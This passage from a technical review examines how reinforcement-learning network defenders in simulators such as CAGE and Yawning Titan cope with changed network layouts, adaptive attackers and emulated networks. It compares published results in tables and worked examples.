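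Here $z_i$ is the row for host $i$, and $\phi_v$, $\phi_a$ and $\phi_g$ are small neural networks. The network $\phi_v$ computes the host's contribution, $\phi_a$ gives it a weight (its "attention"), and $\phi_g$ turns the pooled result into an update of the summary. The model attaches $g$ to every host's row before it scores the actions.

The pooling function has to give the same result whatever order the hosts are in, as a sum, an average or a maximum does. A sum grows with the number of hosts, so a large network can produce totals that never occurred in training. To avoid this, King and colleagues use an average or a maximum. But in a plain average, one compromised host contributes 1/13 of the summary in a network of 13 hosts and only 1/1,000 in a network of 1,000, though the attention weights can partly compensate. A maximum reflects the worst host but not how many others are in the same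 condition.

The model that collapsed after renumbering used the same message passing as the other two, but failed because its last stage took the hosts in a fixed order. So even when a policy receives the network as a graph, every later stage must also ignore host order.

These agents also receive more information than the 52 bits given to earlier CAGE 2 defenders. They observe operating systems and a marker that flags the operational server as important. Part of their advantage over older defenders may come from this information rather than the graph design. A policy could also use the marker to follow a role from one machine to another. If a company moved its payroll to a new host, the policy could protect that host, provided somebody moved the marker too.

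### Tests on networks the policy has not met

In the Yawning Titan simulator, King and colleagues trained each policy for 5 million steps on a single random network. They then ran it without retraining for ten episodes on each of 50 new random networks with the same number of hosts. A score of 1 means the attacker never compromised a host.

| Policy | 10 hosts | 20 hosts | 40 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
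| Standard observations, ordinary neural network | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Graph model with fixed order | 0.42 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Graph model with actions per host | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| The same with attention pooling | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.996 |
| Earlier graph design by Doorman and colleagues | 0.74 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

With 40 hosts, the attention model defended unseen networks almost perfectly. King and colleagues suggest that a larger training network produces more varied situations and so forces the policy to learn a more general rule. However, the attention model's scores don't rise steadily with network size, and on 10 hosts the simpler order-independent model did hardly better than the standard policy. Doorman and colleagues' 2022 design is also order-independent, but it failed on 20 and 40 hosts after scoring about as well as the others in training. King and colleagues give its different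 learning algorithm and its sum pooling as possible reasons. An order-independent design lets a policy carry over to a new network, but only if training finds a policy that does so.

King and colleagues also added and removed hosts in CAGE 2, again without retraining. Adding or removing one host made little difference in most cases, except that removing an enterprise server hurt the simpler model. That model had learned to concentrate on the enterprise machines and rarely defended the user subnet, and it lacked the summary of the whole network needed to determine when its priorities should change. Both models had difficulty when they filled the user subnet with eight extra machines.

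Ramamurthy and Dhir got worse results with a different graph design. They tested seven agents built on the message-passing design in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response*, each labelled with a network size from 10 to 16 hosts. Against Meander, each agent lost an average of 19 to 36 points at the size in its label and 49 to 94 points at every other size, even when the size differed by one host.

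These results are hard to reconcile with King and colleagues' finding that one extra host barely matters. Training length may explain some of the difference. The seven agents trained for 800,000 steps, or 8,000 episodes of 100 steps, while King and colleagues report 100,000 episodes in their main text and a million in their appendix. Uneven tuning may also contribute, because each team was testing its own method against other people's, and researchers tend to tune their own more carefully.

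### Transformers and targeting by rule

A Transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, can also make a policy independent of host order. It compares every host with every other one, so information doesn't have to travel from neighbour to neighbour as it does in message passing. Symes Thompson and Mavroudis used one in Yawning Titan, treating each host as a separate entity with its own description. They trained it on networks of 10, 20 and 40 hosts, either on one fixed layout or on a new random layout in each episode, and trained an ordinary neural network in the same two ways.

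On a single layout, the Transformer and the ordinary policy, which is tied to numbered slots, did about equally well. When the layout changed in every episode, the ordinary policy struggled to learn at all, while the Transformer learned well. The Transformer also defended networks of sizes it hadn't trained on about as well as policies trained at those sizes. The ordinary policy couldn't be tested this way because its input has a fixed length.

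In TERLA, which Dudman developed with Martyn Bull, a fixed rule chooses which host to act on, rather than the learned policy. In CAGE Challenge 4, TERLA converts the observations into a graph and compresses them into 70 numbers, whatever the size of the network. The policy then chooses one of five actions: do nothing, check the least compromised host for malware, or act on the most compromised host by removing an intruder, restoring the host or placing a decoy on it. The rule ranks hosts with both a process alert and a network alert as most compromised, followed by those with only a process alert and then those with only a network alert.

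Dudman ran each kind of defender for 100 episodes of 500 steps.

| Defender in CAGE 4 | Average score |
|---|---|
| No actions | −6,650 |
| Random actions | −5,150 |
| Five ordinary PPO agents | −2,825 |
| Five separate TERLA agents | −2,773 |
| One TERLA policy used in all five places | −2,048 |

The five TERLA agents did no better than ordinary PPO, since a gap of 52 points is small next to a standard deviation of about 900 per episode. But they acted only 6 to 7 percent of the time, compared with about a third for the PPO agents. The single policy did better than either, probably in part because it learned from attacks on every part of the network. The experiment shows that one policy can serve networks of different shapes and sizes. It doesn't test the policy on a network it hadn't trained on, because the policy had trained on all five parts before the test.

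The targeting rule carries over to any network that produces the same two kinds of alert. However, the policy cannot prioritise the payroll server over an office machine with the same alerts, because the rule takes the first match in the list. Host numbering therefore still affects which of the tied hosts the defender protects. Dudman points out that CAGE 4's observations contain nothing that would allow better priorities. TERLA also has no actions for blocking traffic.

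### Training on many networks

The second remedy is to vary the training networks. The usual name for it is domain randomisation, a technique from robotics, where engineers randomise the lighting, textures and physics of a simulator. As Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, explain, the hope is that with enough variety the real world will look like just another variation. The policy $\pi$ no longer has to do well in one network but on average over a distribution $p(M)$ of networks:

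$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[G(\pi, M)\right]$$

where $G(\pi,M)$ is the return of the policy in network $M$. A rule tied to slot 3 earns little on this average if the payroll server's slot changes from one network to the next. The engineer has to choose $p(M)$, however, and the formula promises nothing about networks outside it. Zhou and colleagues, who work on agents that simulate attacks, use a language model to write varied but plausible host configurations. A new configuration changes how hosts respond, while the available actions stay the same.

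Ramamurthy and Dhir test this remedy for a defender in the most detail. Their agent, GACD, trains on networks from a generator that randomly chooses the number of subnets, the number of hosts and where the attacker starts. Each network has either the B-line or the Meander attacker. Since a network with three operational servers can produce three times the penalties of a network with one, they rescale the rewards to the range of CAGE 2 so that large networks don't dominate training.

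GACD is also designed to handle gaps between the training networks. A graph encoder maps each state of a network to a point, and states with the same layout form a cluster. An attack or a blocked connection can push the state into the empty space between clusters, where the policy has not been trained. GACD therefore uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible, to spread the clusters evenly across the space so that a new state lands near familiar ones. However, an action that worked for those familiar states may not be right for the new one, and spreading the clusters could make an unusual network look more ordinary than it is.

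GACD's scores did not change when Ramamurthy and Dhir shuffled the hosts. On the original CAGE 2 network, however, it averaged −42 against the B-line attacker, while the specialised PPO agent averaged −13. The gap was smaller against Meander, where GACD averaged −20 and the PPO agent −16.

More variety also made learning harder. The best version of GACD averaged −34 with 4 training layouts, −29 with 64 and −178 with 1,024, and the simplest version fell from −36 to −876 over the same range. Ramamurthy and Dhir say a training run lasts about 20,000 episodes. If every run was that long, each layout came up about 5,000 times when there were 4 but only about 20 times when there were 1,024, so longer training might recover part of the loss. They estimate that GACD already needs 3 to 10 times as much training as other leading agents to match them.

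The other experiments leave some doubt about how well GACD handles new networks. In one, the network changed halfway through an episode. The ordinary PPO agent's average penalty rose from about 0.5 to 2.8 points per step, close to the maximum of 3, while GACD's rose only from 0.7 to between 1.2 and 1.3. But GACD had already trained on the second network, and a message-passing agent without optimal transport did at least as well after the change, with penalties of 0.9 to 1.1 points. In the comparison with the seven message-passing agents, GACD had the best score at every network size from 10 to 16 hosts, but only after further training on the test networks.

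### Learning to adapt quickly

Domain randomisation produces one fixed policy for all networks. Meta-learning instead looks for a starting point from which a policy can adapt to a new network after a little practice. A well-known method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), has two loops. In the inner loop, the agent starts from shared weights $\theta$, practises in one network $M$ and takes a few small steps that improve its expected return $J_M$ there. With a single step of size $\alpha$, the adapted weights are

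$$\theta_M = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J_M(\theta)$$

The outer loop then changes $\theta$ to raise the average of $J_M(\theta_M)$ over many networks. It therefore favors starting points that perform well after adaptation, even if the unadapted policy is mediocre.

The available numbers come from agents that simulate attacks. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) built six versions of one simulated company that differed only in their addresses, then trained agents on five and tested them on the sixth. Only the two meta-learning agents, which used MAML and Reptile, a simpler method, could keep learning on the sixth.

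| Attack-simulation agent | Success with unseen addresses |
|---|---|
| Random valid actions | 6% |
| Value learning on text that includes addresses | 0% |
| Value learning on 12 address-free features | 2–3% |
| The same features with Reptile | 3% |
| The same features with MAML | 40% |
| Hosts described by role instead of address | 66% |
| Language model without training in the simulator | 95% |

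The agent in the second row had succeeded in every episode on all five training versions. It used a language model to convert the description of the network into numbers, and these numbers differed greatly between two descriptions that differed only in their addresses. Five sets of addresses were evidently too few for it to learn that addresses don't matter. The role-based agent didn't need to learn this, because fixed rules replaced each address with a description such as "a controlled host that offers a certain service". Here a suitable description of the network helped more than varied training or adaptation.

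MAML reached 40 percent after 150 practice episodes on the new network. The agent without adaptation used the same features but trained for only 5,000 episodes, compared with MAML's 100,000. Even on a network it had trained on, it succeeded in only 25 to 35 percent of episodes, so the gap between them isn't due to adaptation alone. The language model did best, but it needs a lot of computation for every decision, and 12 of its 13 failures came from repeated invalid commands.

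There appear to be no similar results for network defenders. The practice would also be harder to arrange for a defender, because each of those 150 episodes would be an attack on the new network. That would require either a simulator of the network or a long series of staged intrusions.

### Larger networks, new machines and the original network

Size remains a problem even for policies that accept any number of hosts. King and colleagues trained their models on 40 hosts in Yawning Titan and tested them on networks of up to 100. The attention model stayed nearly perfect up to 50 hosts, then got worse faster than the simpler model, which had started a little lower. Both still scored more than twice as high on the largest networks as the standard policies did on the smallest. But a medium-sized company can have thousands of machines, and King and colleagues list the small size of their test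 networks as a limitation.

Ramamurthy and Dhir tested GACD on 1,000 hosts in ten subnets, where it averaged −2.4 against Meander and −51 against B-line. Meander has little chance of getting through a subnet of 100 machines in 100 steps, which helps explain why the first score is better than any defender's on the original 13 hosts. Even B-line disrupted the operational server only 23 times in 50 episodes. Ramamurthy and Dhir acknowledge that a good attacker is difficult to design for a network of this size, so the test is weak evidence of how GACD would handle a capable one.

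Symes Thompson and Mavroudis expect their approach to work on any network layout as long as the network contains familiar types of entity. An unfamiliar operating system is a problem for King and colleagues' design, which gives each known operating system its own position in a host's description. An operating system that was absent from training has either no position or one whose weights were never trained. The policy can still process the host's connections and alerts, but it has no basis for choosing a decoy that would run on that host.

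New actions need training as well. If a company bought a tool that could suspend user accounts, a graph policy would need a new output for that action, and the output's weights would start random. When King and colleagues moved from CAGE 2 to CAGE 4, which has different actions, they could reuse their design with small changes, but they had to train new agents.

General policies can also perform worse on the network they were trained on. The loss was small in King and colleagues' tests, where the order-independent models scored totals of −60.1 and −62.1, against −57.3 for the fixed-order model and −54.6 for the competition winner. Against B-line, however, GACD lost more than three times as many points as the specialised agent. The better choice depends on how often the layout changes. A specialised policy would do better on a network that never changed, but a single complete renumbering would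 lose it far more points than it had gained.

### Learned and rule-based defenders in CAGE Challenge 4

CAGE 4 compared learned defenders with hand-written rules on networks with changing layouts, where relying on a fixed list of hosts is a disadvantage. King and colleagues entered five copies of their attention model, each trained separately for its part of the network. Their entry finished fifth overall and was the best of those that didn't rely on hand-written rules. They report that the organisers' review, *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* by Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, identified failure to adapt to the random layouts as the main weakness of the other learned entries.

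The ranking supports graph policies over other learned defenders, but four entries with hand-written rules did better. Such a rule can refer to "any host with a process alert", so it applies to a new layout without training. Its writer has already decided which details matter, whereas a learning agent has to discover them from rewards. The rule writers also knew that they would face CAGE 4's timetable and its single scripted attacker, and Dudman notes that the best entries were designed specifically to win the challenge. Their lead shows that rules can cope with changing layouts, but the competition didn't test them under any other kind of change.

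## When attackers change their behaviour

An intruder can change behaviour even when the company's network stays exactly as it was in training. This also changes the defender's environment, and it can lower the defender's score as much as shuffling the hosts does.

### The attacker as part of the transition probabilities

A defender's transition probabilities depend on how the machines respond to both sides' actions and on how the attacker chooses its own. If the attacker takes action $b$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(b \mid s)$, the defender experiences

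$$P_\mu(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \mu(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

where $T$ gives the probability of the next state once both sides have acted. A patch changes $T$. A new tactic changes $\mu$, and $P_\mu$ changes with it although every machine behaves as before. Suppose an exploit takes over a certain server 80 percent of the time. If the attacker tries it at every step, the server falls with a probability of 0.8 per step. If the attacker idles half the time, the probability is 0.4, as if someone had partly patched the server. (Some scripts also remember which hosts they have exploited, so $s$ has to include the attacker's memory.)

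Ordinary drift, such as a department adding two servers, may hurt a policy, help it or make no difference. An adaptive attacker, however, chooses $\mu$ to minimise the defender's return, so it steers towards the states the policy handles worst, however rare they were in training.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A defender can watch either a server or a backup machine. It loses 10 points if the attacker hits the server while it is unwatched, 5 if the attacker hits the unwatched backup machine, and nothing if the attacker hits the machine being watched. If the defender always watches the server and the attacker picks its target by tossing a coin, the defender loses an average of 2.5 points per attack. If the attacker notices this habit and always attacks the backup machine, the average loss doubles to 5.

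### Weaker attackers that did more damage

Even attackers that don't adapt can make a trained defender perform worse. Meander normally never returns to a machine it has exploited, even after the defender evicts it. Wolk and colleagues slightly modified it to create RandomMeander, which chooses its targets at random from all the hosts it knows about. RandomMeander is less efficient because it wastes turns on machines it already controls. A defender that does nothing loses 794 points to it over 100 steps, compared with 972 to Meander.

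Five of the six learned defenders that Wolk and colleagues tested did worse against RandomMeander, by 11 to 65 percent. The tuned single model's score fell from −22.8 to −37.5. Wolk and colleagues think part of the reason is that the attacker came back to machines it had lost, which the defenders had never experienced. The sixth defender, with separate policies for action and target, improved from −57.9 to −42.1, perhaps because it was less closely fitted to Meander. Most of the losses were only a few points, and all six defenders still scored far better than the simple restore rule, which scored −175.

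King and colleagues found a much larger effect with a simpler change. At each turn, their "Sleepy" versions of B-line and Meander have a 50 percent chance of doing nothing and otherwise act as usual. They compare this to a defender that trained against automated attackers and then meets a slower human. They tested their own fixed-order graph model and Cardiff University's winning CAGE 2 defender without retraining either.

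The graph model scored 50 percent better against the slowed B-line and about the same or slightly better against the slowed Meander. The Cardiff defender's score worsened by up to 1,982 percent. It had lost 16.6 points to the ordinary Meander over 100 steps, and an increase of that size would raise the loss to about 346.

King and colleagues attribute their model's robustness to its graph design. But the same model's performance collapsed when they renumbered the hosts, so tolerating a slower attacker doesn't imply tolerating a new layout. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the graph, because only the Cardiff defender has to decide which attacker it is facing.

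### How the selector chose the wrong specialist

The Cardiff defender contains one policy trained against B-line, another trained against Meander, and a hand-written rule that selects between them. Such designs generally did best in CAGE 2. Kiely and colleagues explain that a policy trained against one attacker does poorly against others, while one trained against all of them gives up some performance against each. With a selector, each policy has to learn only one attacker.

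King and colleagues report that the Cardiff defender used its B-line specialist against the slowed Meander, but they don't give the selection rule. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes another team's selector in enough detail to show how such a mistake can happen. The selector decides once per episode, at the fourth step. It chooses the Meander specialist if the attacker has scanned two different hosts by then, and the B-line specialist otherwise. Over 1,000 episodes with the two standard attackers, it chose correctly every time.

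Suppose this rule is applied to the slowed Meander, which has to discover which hosts exist before it can scan two of them and so needs at least three moves. With an even chance of idling at each step, it makes that many moves in the first four steps in only 5 of 16 cases, or 31 percent. In at least 69 percent of episodes, the selector therefore counts fewer than two scanned hosts and hands control to the B-line specialist, which has never trained against Meander and stays in control for the rest of the episode.

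Because the attacker moved slowly, the selector lacked the evidence it relied on, and its rule had no option for an attacker that was neither B-line nor Meander. An intruder that knew the rule could exploit it by staying quiet for the first four steps, which would be enough to bring in the wrong specialist, and then attacking at full speed.

Deciding more often helps only if the selector identifies the attacker correctly. Foley and colleagues also tested a selector trained with PPO. When it decided once, at the fourth step, it recognised B-line 77 percent of the time but never recognised Meander. When it decided at every step, it was right 30 percent of the time against B-line and 43 percent against Meander.

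*Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2024) describes a defender that had more success by deciding repeatedly which policy to use. It is built on a behaviour tree, a hierarchy of checks and subtasks that the agent runs through again at each step. One learned component estimates which strategy the attacker is using, and the tree can switch policies in the middle of an episode. Against RedSwitch, the attacker that changes from Meander to B-line at a random moment, it scored 39 percent better on average than a leading earlier defender. However, both halves of RedSwitch are standard CAGE 2 scripts. A selector that can choose only between "B-line" and "Meander" will still label a new kind of attacker as one of the two, unless a separate out-of-distribution alarm flags it as unfamiliar.

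### Training against one attacker

To measure how much worse the defence performs with the wrong specialist, Foley and colleagues ran each of their specialists against both attackers for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. One of the two B-line specialists observes the usual 52 bits plus a bit for whether its last action worked, and the other observes a list of 27 numbers.

| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander |
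|---|---|---|
| Trained on Meander | −24.9 | −17.7 |
| Trained on B-line, 53 bits | −14.4 | −145.3 |
| Trained on B-line, 27 numbers | −13.0 | −269.6 |

Of the two B-line specialists, the one that performed better against B-line performed worse against Meander. Scores against this unfamiliar attacker also varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of 124 and 235 points.

The Meander specialist lost only 7 more points to B-line than to Meander. Foley and colleagues suggest that this is because Meander explores the whole network, so a defender has to learn to protect all of it, while B-line's predictable route encourages overfitting. Training against Meander doesn't always prepare a defender for B-line, though. An older defender with a different neural network, which they also trained against Meander, lost 124 points to B-line and 30 to Meander.

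King and colleagues also trained their graph models on a single attacker. The model trained only on Meander did slightly worse against Meander than the model trained on both attackers. If that result holds more widely, training against varied attackers doesn't always have the penalty that Kiely and colleagues describe, and some of what a defender learns from one attacker is useful against another.

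### Attackers with new actions

In all these tests, the attackers used actions that CAGE 2 already contained. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) gave the attacker two new ones. The first floods a machine with traffic, which disrupts its services and can distract the defender, but the attacker cannot advance on a machine while flooding it. The second is a stealthy exploit that the defender's monitoring detects 10 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the ordinary exploit.

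Nobody knew in advance how best to use these actions, so the researchers trained attackers with PPO against fixed defenders. An attacker that earns points only for compromised machines and disruption gets little guidance on how to carry out a long attack. The researchers therefore designed a behaviour tree that rewards the attacker for progress. In the full version, the attacker must first flood at least three machines. It then earns rewards for moving from the user machines to the enterprise servers, reaching the operational server and disrupting it repeatedly. The attacker's policy also receives the current stage of the tree as an input.

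Training ran for 12,500 episodes. The researchers repeated it four times for each setting and kept the attacker that disrupted the operational server in the largest share of steps.

Learned attackers were dangerous even without new actions. Neither B-line nor Meander ever disrupted the server against the Cardiff defender, but a learned attacker with the same actions disrupted it in 66 percent of steps. The learned attacker never disrupted the server against the other defender, King and colleagues' graph policy with attention pooling (called KEEP in the study). However, KEEP lost 42.1 points to it, compared with 14.9 to B-line and 16.8 to Meander.

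The researchers then retrained KEEP against a mixture of the learned attacker, B-line and Meander. They did not retrain the Cardiff defender because its selector would have needed major changes.

| Actions added for the attacker | Learned attacker, before retraining | Learned attacker, after | B-line, after | Meander, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 | −35.9 | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| Flooding | −392.4 | −21.3 | −19.1 | −21.5 |
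| Stealthy exploit | −757.5 | −55.2 | −24.9 | −21.7 |
| Both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −21.2 | −18.8 |

With both new actions available, the attacker disrupted the server in 63 percent of steps before retraining and in none afterwards. For comparison, a defender that does nothing loses about 1,134 points to B-line over the same 100 steps, so an attack KEEP had not been trained against removed most of the benefit of using KEEP.

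The stealthy exploit shows why. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an attacker has just exploited a host, and no alert appears. If 95 percent of exploits are detected, the chance of a hidden compromise is about 0.6 percent, and leaving the host alone is a good choice. If only 10 percent are detected, the chance is about 9 percent. The absence of an alert now warrants a different response, but the agent can't tell from the observation that the detection rate has changed.

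Potteiger and colleagues call the retrained defender's drop in performance against the original attackers marginal, and it is small next to the hundreds of points gained. Against B-line, though, the defender lost 14.9 points before retraining and 3 to 10 more afterwards, an increase of up to two-thirds.

A larger gap in the evidence is that the researchers tested the retrained KEEP on the attackers it had just trained against. They did not train a new attacker to find weaknesses in the updated policy, as an adaptive opponent would do next. However, the first round of attacks may overstate the immediate danger, because a real intruder would rarely get 12,500 practice runs against a company's defender unless it had obtained a copy of the policy and could run it in a simulator.

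### Self-play and equilibrium

In self-play, the attacker and defender repeat this contest for many rounds, each learning from the other. If each learns only the best response to the other's latest policy, they can cycle through the same policies without improving. In the example with two machines, a defender that watches the server drives the attacker to the backup machine. The defender follows, and the attacker returns to the server.

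Fictitious self-play avoids this by having each side respond to a mixture of all the policies its opponent has learned so far. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) uses rounds in which the defender learns a best response to the attacker's current mixture, the attacker does the same against the defender's, and each adds its new response to its own mixture. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixtures approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own.

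In the example, the equilibrium defender watches the server two-thirds of the time. It loses an average of 10 × 1/3 = 3.33 points to an attack on the server and 5 × 2/3 = 3.33 points to an attack on the backup machine, so the attacker gains nothing by learning the defender's habits. However, it also loses 3.33 points to the coin-tossing attacker, while the defender that always watched the server lost only 2.5.

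In general, let $J(\pi,\mu)$ be the defender's expected return and $M$ the set of attacker policies in the model. The equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^*,\mu) \ \ge\ V = \max_\pi \min_{\mu \in M} J(\pi,\mu) \quad \text{for every } \mu \in M$$

So no attacker in $M$ can push the defender's expected return below $V$, even one that knows the policy. If attackers gain new actions, $M$ grows, and the worst case over the larger set can be far below $V$. Suppose the attacker in the example learns to steal passwords by phishing, which takes 20 points from the defender whichever machine it watches. The equilibrium defender now loses 20 points per attack instead of 3.33. This does not contradict the original guarantee, which covered only attackers that could not phish.

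Hammar and Stadler's own game shows how narrow $M$ can be. Their attacker chooses when to start and stop an intrusion, but follows a fixed script in between. The defender chooses when to take each of seven responses, in a fixed order from revoking user certificates to blocking all outside traffic. The model conservatively assumes that the attacker can see the defender's alerts and past actions. Under an assumption about how alerts are distributed, Hammar and Stadler prove that a best response for the defender is to act once the estimated probability of an intrusion passes a threshold. The defender therefore only has to learn seven thresholds. But the guarantee covers only changes in the attack's timing. An intruder with a quieter exploit would change the distribution of alerts, which the game treats as fixed.

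The guarantee is harder to obtain in more complex games. Wolk and colleagues note that Hammar and Stadler's earlier self-play system struggled to converge against an adaptive attacker, before the pair reformulated the problem as one of timing.

Another approach, the double-oracle method, starts with a few policies for each side and finds the equilibrium among them. It then adds each side's best response to that equilibrium and repeats. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) explains that the method reaches an equilibrium of the full game if both sides have a finite number of possible policies. It also needs exact best responses, which *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) calls intractable for large network games. That paper and *CyGym* (2025), a simulator for such games, both use deep reinforcement learning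 to approximate them.

An approximate search can miss a strong attack that the model contains. When Potteiger and colleagues trained an attacker on CAGE 2's ordinary rewards, it disrupted the server in only 3 percent of steps against the Cardiff defender. When they used the rewards for progress, the attacker had the same actions but disrupted the server in 66 percent of steps against the same defender. A double-oracle run that relied on the weaker search might have made the Cardiff defender look nearly safe.

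### Broad training and unknown techniques

These results are a good reason to train on many attackers, including ones that learn. Hicks and colleagues recommend that designers write down the range of attackers they expect before building a simulator. Varied attackers make it harder for a policy to succeed by memorising a script's route or speed. Slowed and interrupted attacks are also easy to add because they need no new techniques. After retraining on three attackers, KEEP handled the learned attacker far better and lost only a few points against the others.

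The objection to training against a mix of attackers is that the mix cannot include a technique nobody has thought of. In a simulator that fixed the detection rate for exploits at 95 percent, training against B-line, Meander and a hundred variants of them would not have exposed the defender to an exploit detected only 10 percent of the time.

Designers can partly prepare a defender for new attack techniques by varying the effects of attacks in training instead of listing techniques. They can lower an exploit's detection rate in some episodes, or vary how quickly an intruder gains root, without knowing how future exploits will work. This should help against new techniques whose effects resemble those of old ones. It would not have prepared a defender for flooding if the simulator could not represent a flooded machine. A defender trained to suspect every silent host may also restore healthy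 ones too often.

For techniques outside that range, someone has to discover the new attack, add it to the simulator and retrain the defender. Potteiger and colleagues also had to design the attacker's reward tree by hand. The old policy remains in use until the retrained defender is ready. This is one reason some researchers have the defender revise its model of the attacker during operation, as in online learning with conjectures and FOE-Dreamer.

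## When a policy moves from the simulator to running machines

The tests with new layouts and new attackers all took place in simulators, where a few lines of code determine whether an exploit works or an alert appears. On running machines, commands get lost, alerts arrive late and people keep working during an attack. A few teams have moved trained policies out of the simulator, mostly into emulation, where real software runs on virtual machines. In the largest known test of this kind, false alerts from ordinary user activity reduced the agents' performance far more than missing machines did.

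### The virtualisation gap and the modelling gap

Hicks and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap in two. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including differences in the machines, their connections, the people who use them and the attackers. The modelling gap comes from turning a network into a reinforcement-learning problem. Designers must decide how much time a step covers, what the agent observes, what each action does on a machine and what earns a reward.

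A more realistic simulator narrows only the virtualisation gap. Training an agent on a company's production network, with its real staff and intruders, would eliminate that gap. But the agent would still receive only a short summary of the network's condition, because a single workstation's disk may hold a terabyte of data. Its reward would also still only approximate what the company wants.

The amount of real time that a simulator step represents is a modelling choice. Discount factors and fixed episode lengths are usually set as if every step took the same amount of time. A penalty 100 steps away is 50 minutes away if a step lasts 30 seconds and more than eight hours away if a step lasts five minutes, but the agent discounts it equally in both cases. The step length therefore determines how far ahead in real time the agent learns to plan. On a real network, actions also take different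 amounts of time and overlap. The R3ACE simulator handles this by running in continuous time, but it has been demonstrated only on a very small problem.

Hicks and colleagues recommend checking a simulator's observations, transitions and rewards against real or emulated software before relying on it. The CAGE 2 version of CybORG is difficult to check this way because it has no emulator. Partly for that reason, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built a replacement, Cyberwheel, which has both a simulator and an emulator.

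### A cyber range with 37 machines

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested defenders on 37 virtual machines in Crate, a Swedish Defence Research Agency platform for security exercises. All the earlier tests they found of learned defenders on emulated networks used fewer than ten machines.

The network had the systems an organisation would need to track maintenance, buy spare parts and store salaries. Simulated users exchanged emails, opened files and used remote desktops, and occasionally a simulated administrator ran commands on other machines. An automated attack tool, Lore, started each episode in control of a log server. In its guided setting, it took the fastest route to the payroll server and ignored machines elsewhere. In its exploratory setting, it chose targets more randomly and had more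 actions available.

An episode lasted two hours, about as long as the attacker needed to reach its goals without opposition. Every 30 seconds, the defender received any new alerts and could shut down a machine, block a machine's traffic to other subnets, or wait. It had no command to reverse a shutdown or a block. Each machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality ($C$), integrity ($I$) and availability ($A$), and the cost of a step was

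$$c_t = \sum_{x \in K_t} (C_x + I_x) + \sum_{x \in F_t} A_x + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{x \in B_t} A_x$$

where $K_t$ is the set of compromised machines, $F_t$ the machines the defender has shut down and $B_t$ those it has blocked. The return is the negative of the total cost.

An office computer had ratings of 2, 5 and 5, so the defender lost 7 points at each step if the attacker controlled it, 5 if the defender had shut it down and 2.5 if the defender had blocked it. A defender that shut down one healthy office computer at the start of an episode therefore lost 1,200 points over the 240 steps. Blocking a computer in advance was worthwhile only if the attacker otherwise had more than a 36 percent chance (2.5/7) of compromising it, even if the block was certain to work. For a shutdown, the threshold was 71 percent.

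The researchers trained two graph policies in a simulator for 2 million steps each, with varied attackers, starting points and layouts. During training, one policy received accurate reports of the attacker's steps, and the other received reports with false-negative and false-positive rates of 1 percent each. They compared these policies with a hand-written rule that acted on any machine with an alert, and with doing nothing. Five people with experience of analysing security logs also defended the network for one episode each, using a dashboard and a web form with the same two commands.

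The results come from 134 episodes, about 30 for each automated defender. The table gives average returns.

| Defender | Guided attacker, no users | Guided attacker, users present | Exploratory attacker, no users | Exploratory attacker, users present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −2,904 | −2,883 | −11,020 | −10,875 |
| Hand-written rule | −4,721 | −9,525 | −11,586 | −12,157 |
| Graph policy trained without noise | −6,307 | −13,205 | −12,422 | −14,270 |
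| Graph policy trained with 1% noise | −3,214 | −5,812 | −7,779 | −8,597 |
| People | not tested | −2,956 | not tested | −2,875 |

### Why ordinary users mattered so much

Against the guided attacker, the presence of users worsened the return by 80 percent for the policy trained with noise, 101 percent for the hand-written rule and 109 percent for the policy trained without noise. False alerts were the main reason. The defenders' software translated alerts into attack steps, such as an attempted connection or the use of a software vulnerability. In trial runs with no attacker, the average false-alert rate for each attack step was 1.7 percent per time step without users and 3.3 percent with them. Over 240 time steps, that is about four false alerts per attack step without users and eight with them.

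The defenders treated many of these alerts as attacks. Against the guided attacker, the policy trained without noise lost 11,770 points to its own defensive actions when users were present, up from 5,491 without them. Damage by the attacker also rose, from 816 to 1,435 points, perhaps because the attacker gained time while the agent dealt with false alerts. With the exploratory attacker, the presence of users worsened returns by only 5 to 14 percent, which may be because its scans of office computers were already causing similar alerts.

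Randomly removing machines from a group of three servers before each episode had no significant effect on any defender. However, the guided attacker didn't target any of those three servers. The researchers also didn't add, reconnect or renumber any machines, so the result is weak evidence of how the defenders would handle larger changes in layout.

The policy trained without noise was good at stopping the attacker but did worse than doing nothing in all four settings. With users present, it cut the guided attacker's damage from 2,883 to 1,435 points, but its own defences incurred penalties eight times as large as that reduction. It acted even more readily than the hand-written rule because it also responded to alerts on related machines. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that the learned agents were more efficient overall than the rule, but their averages support this only for the policy trained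 with noise.

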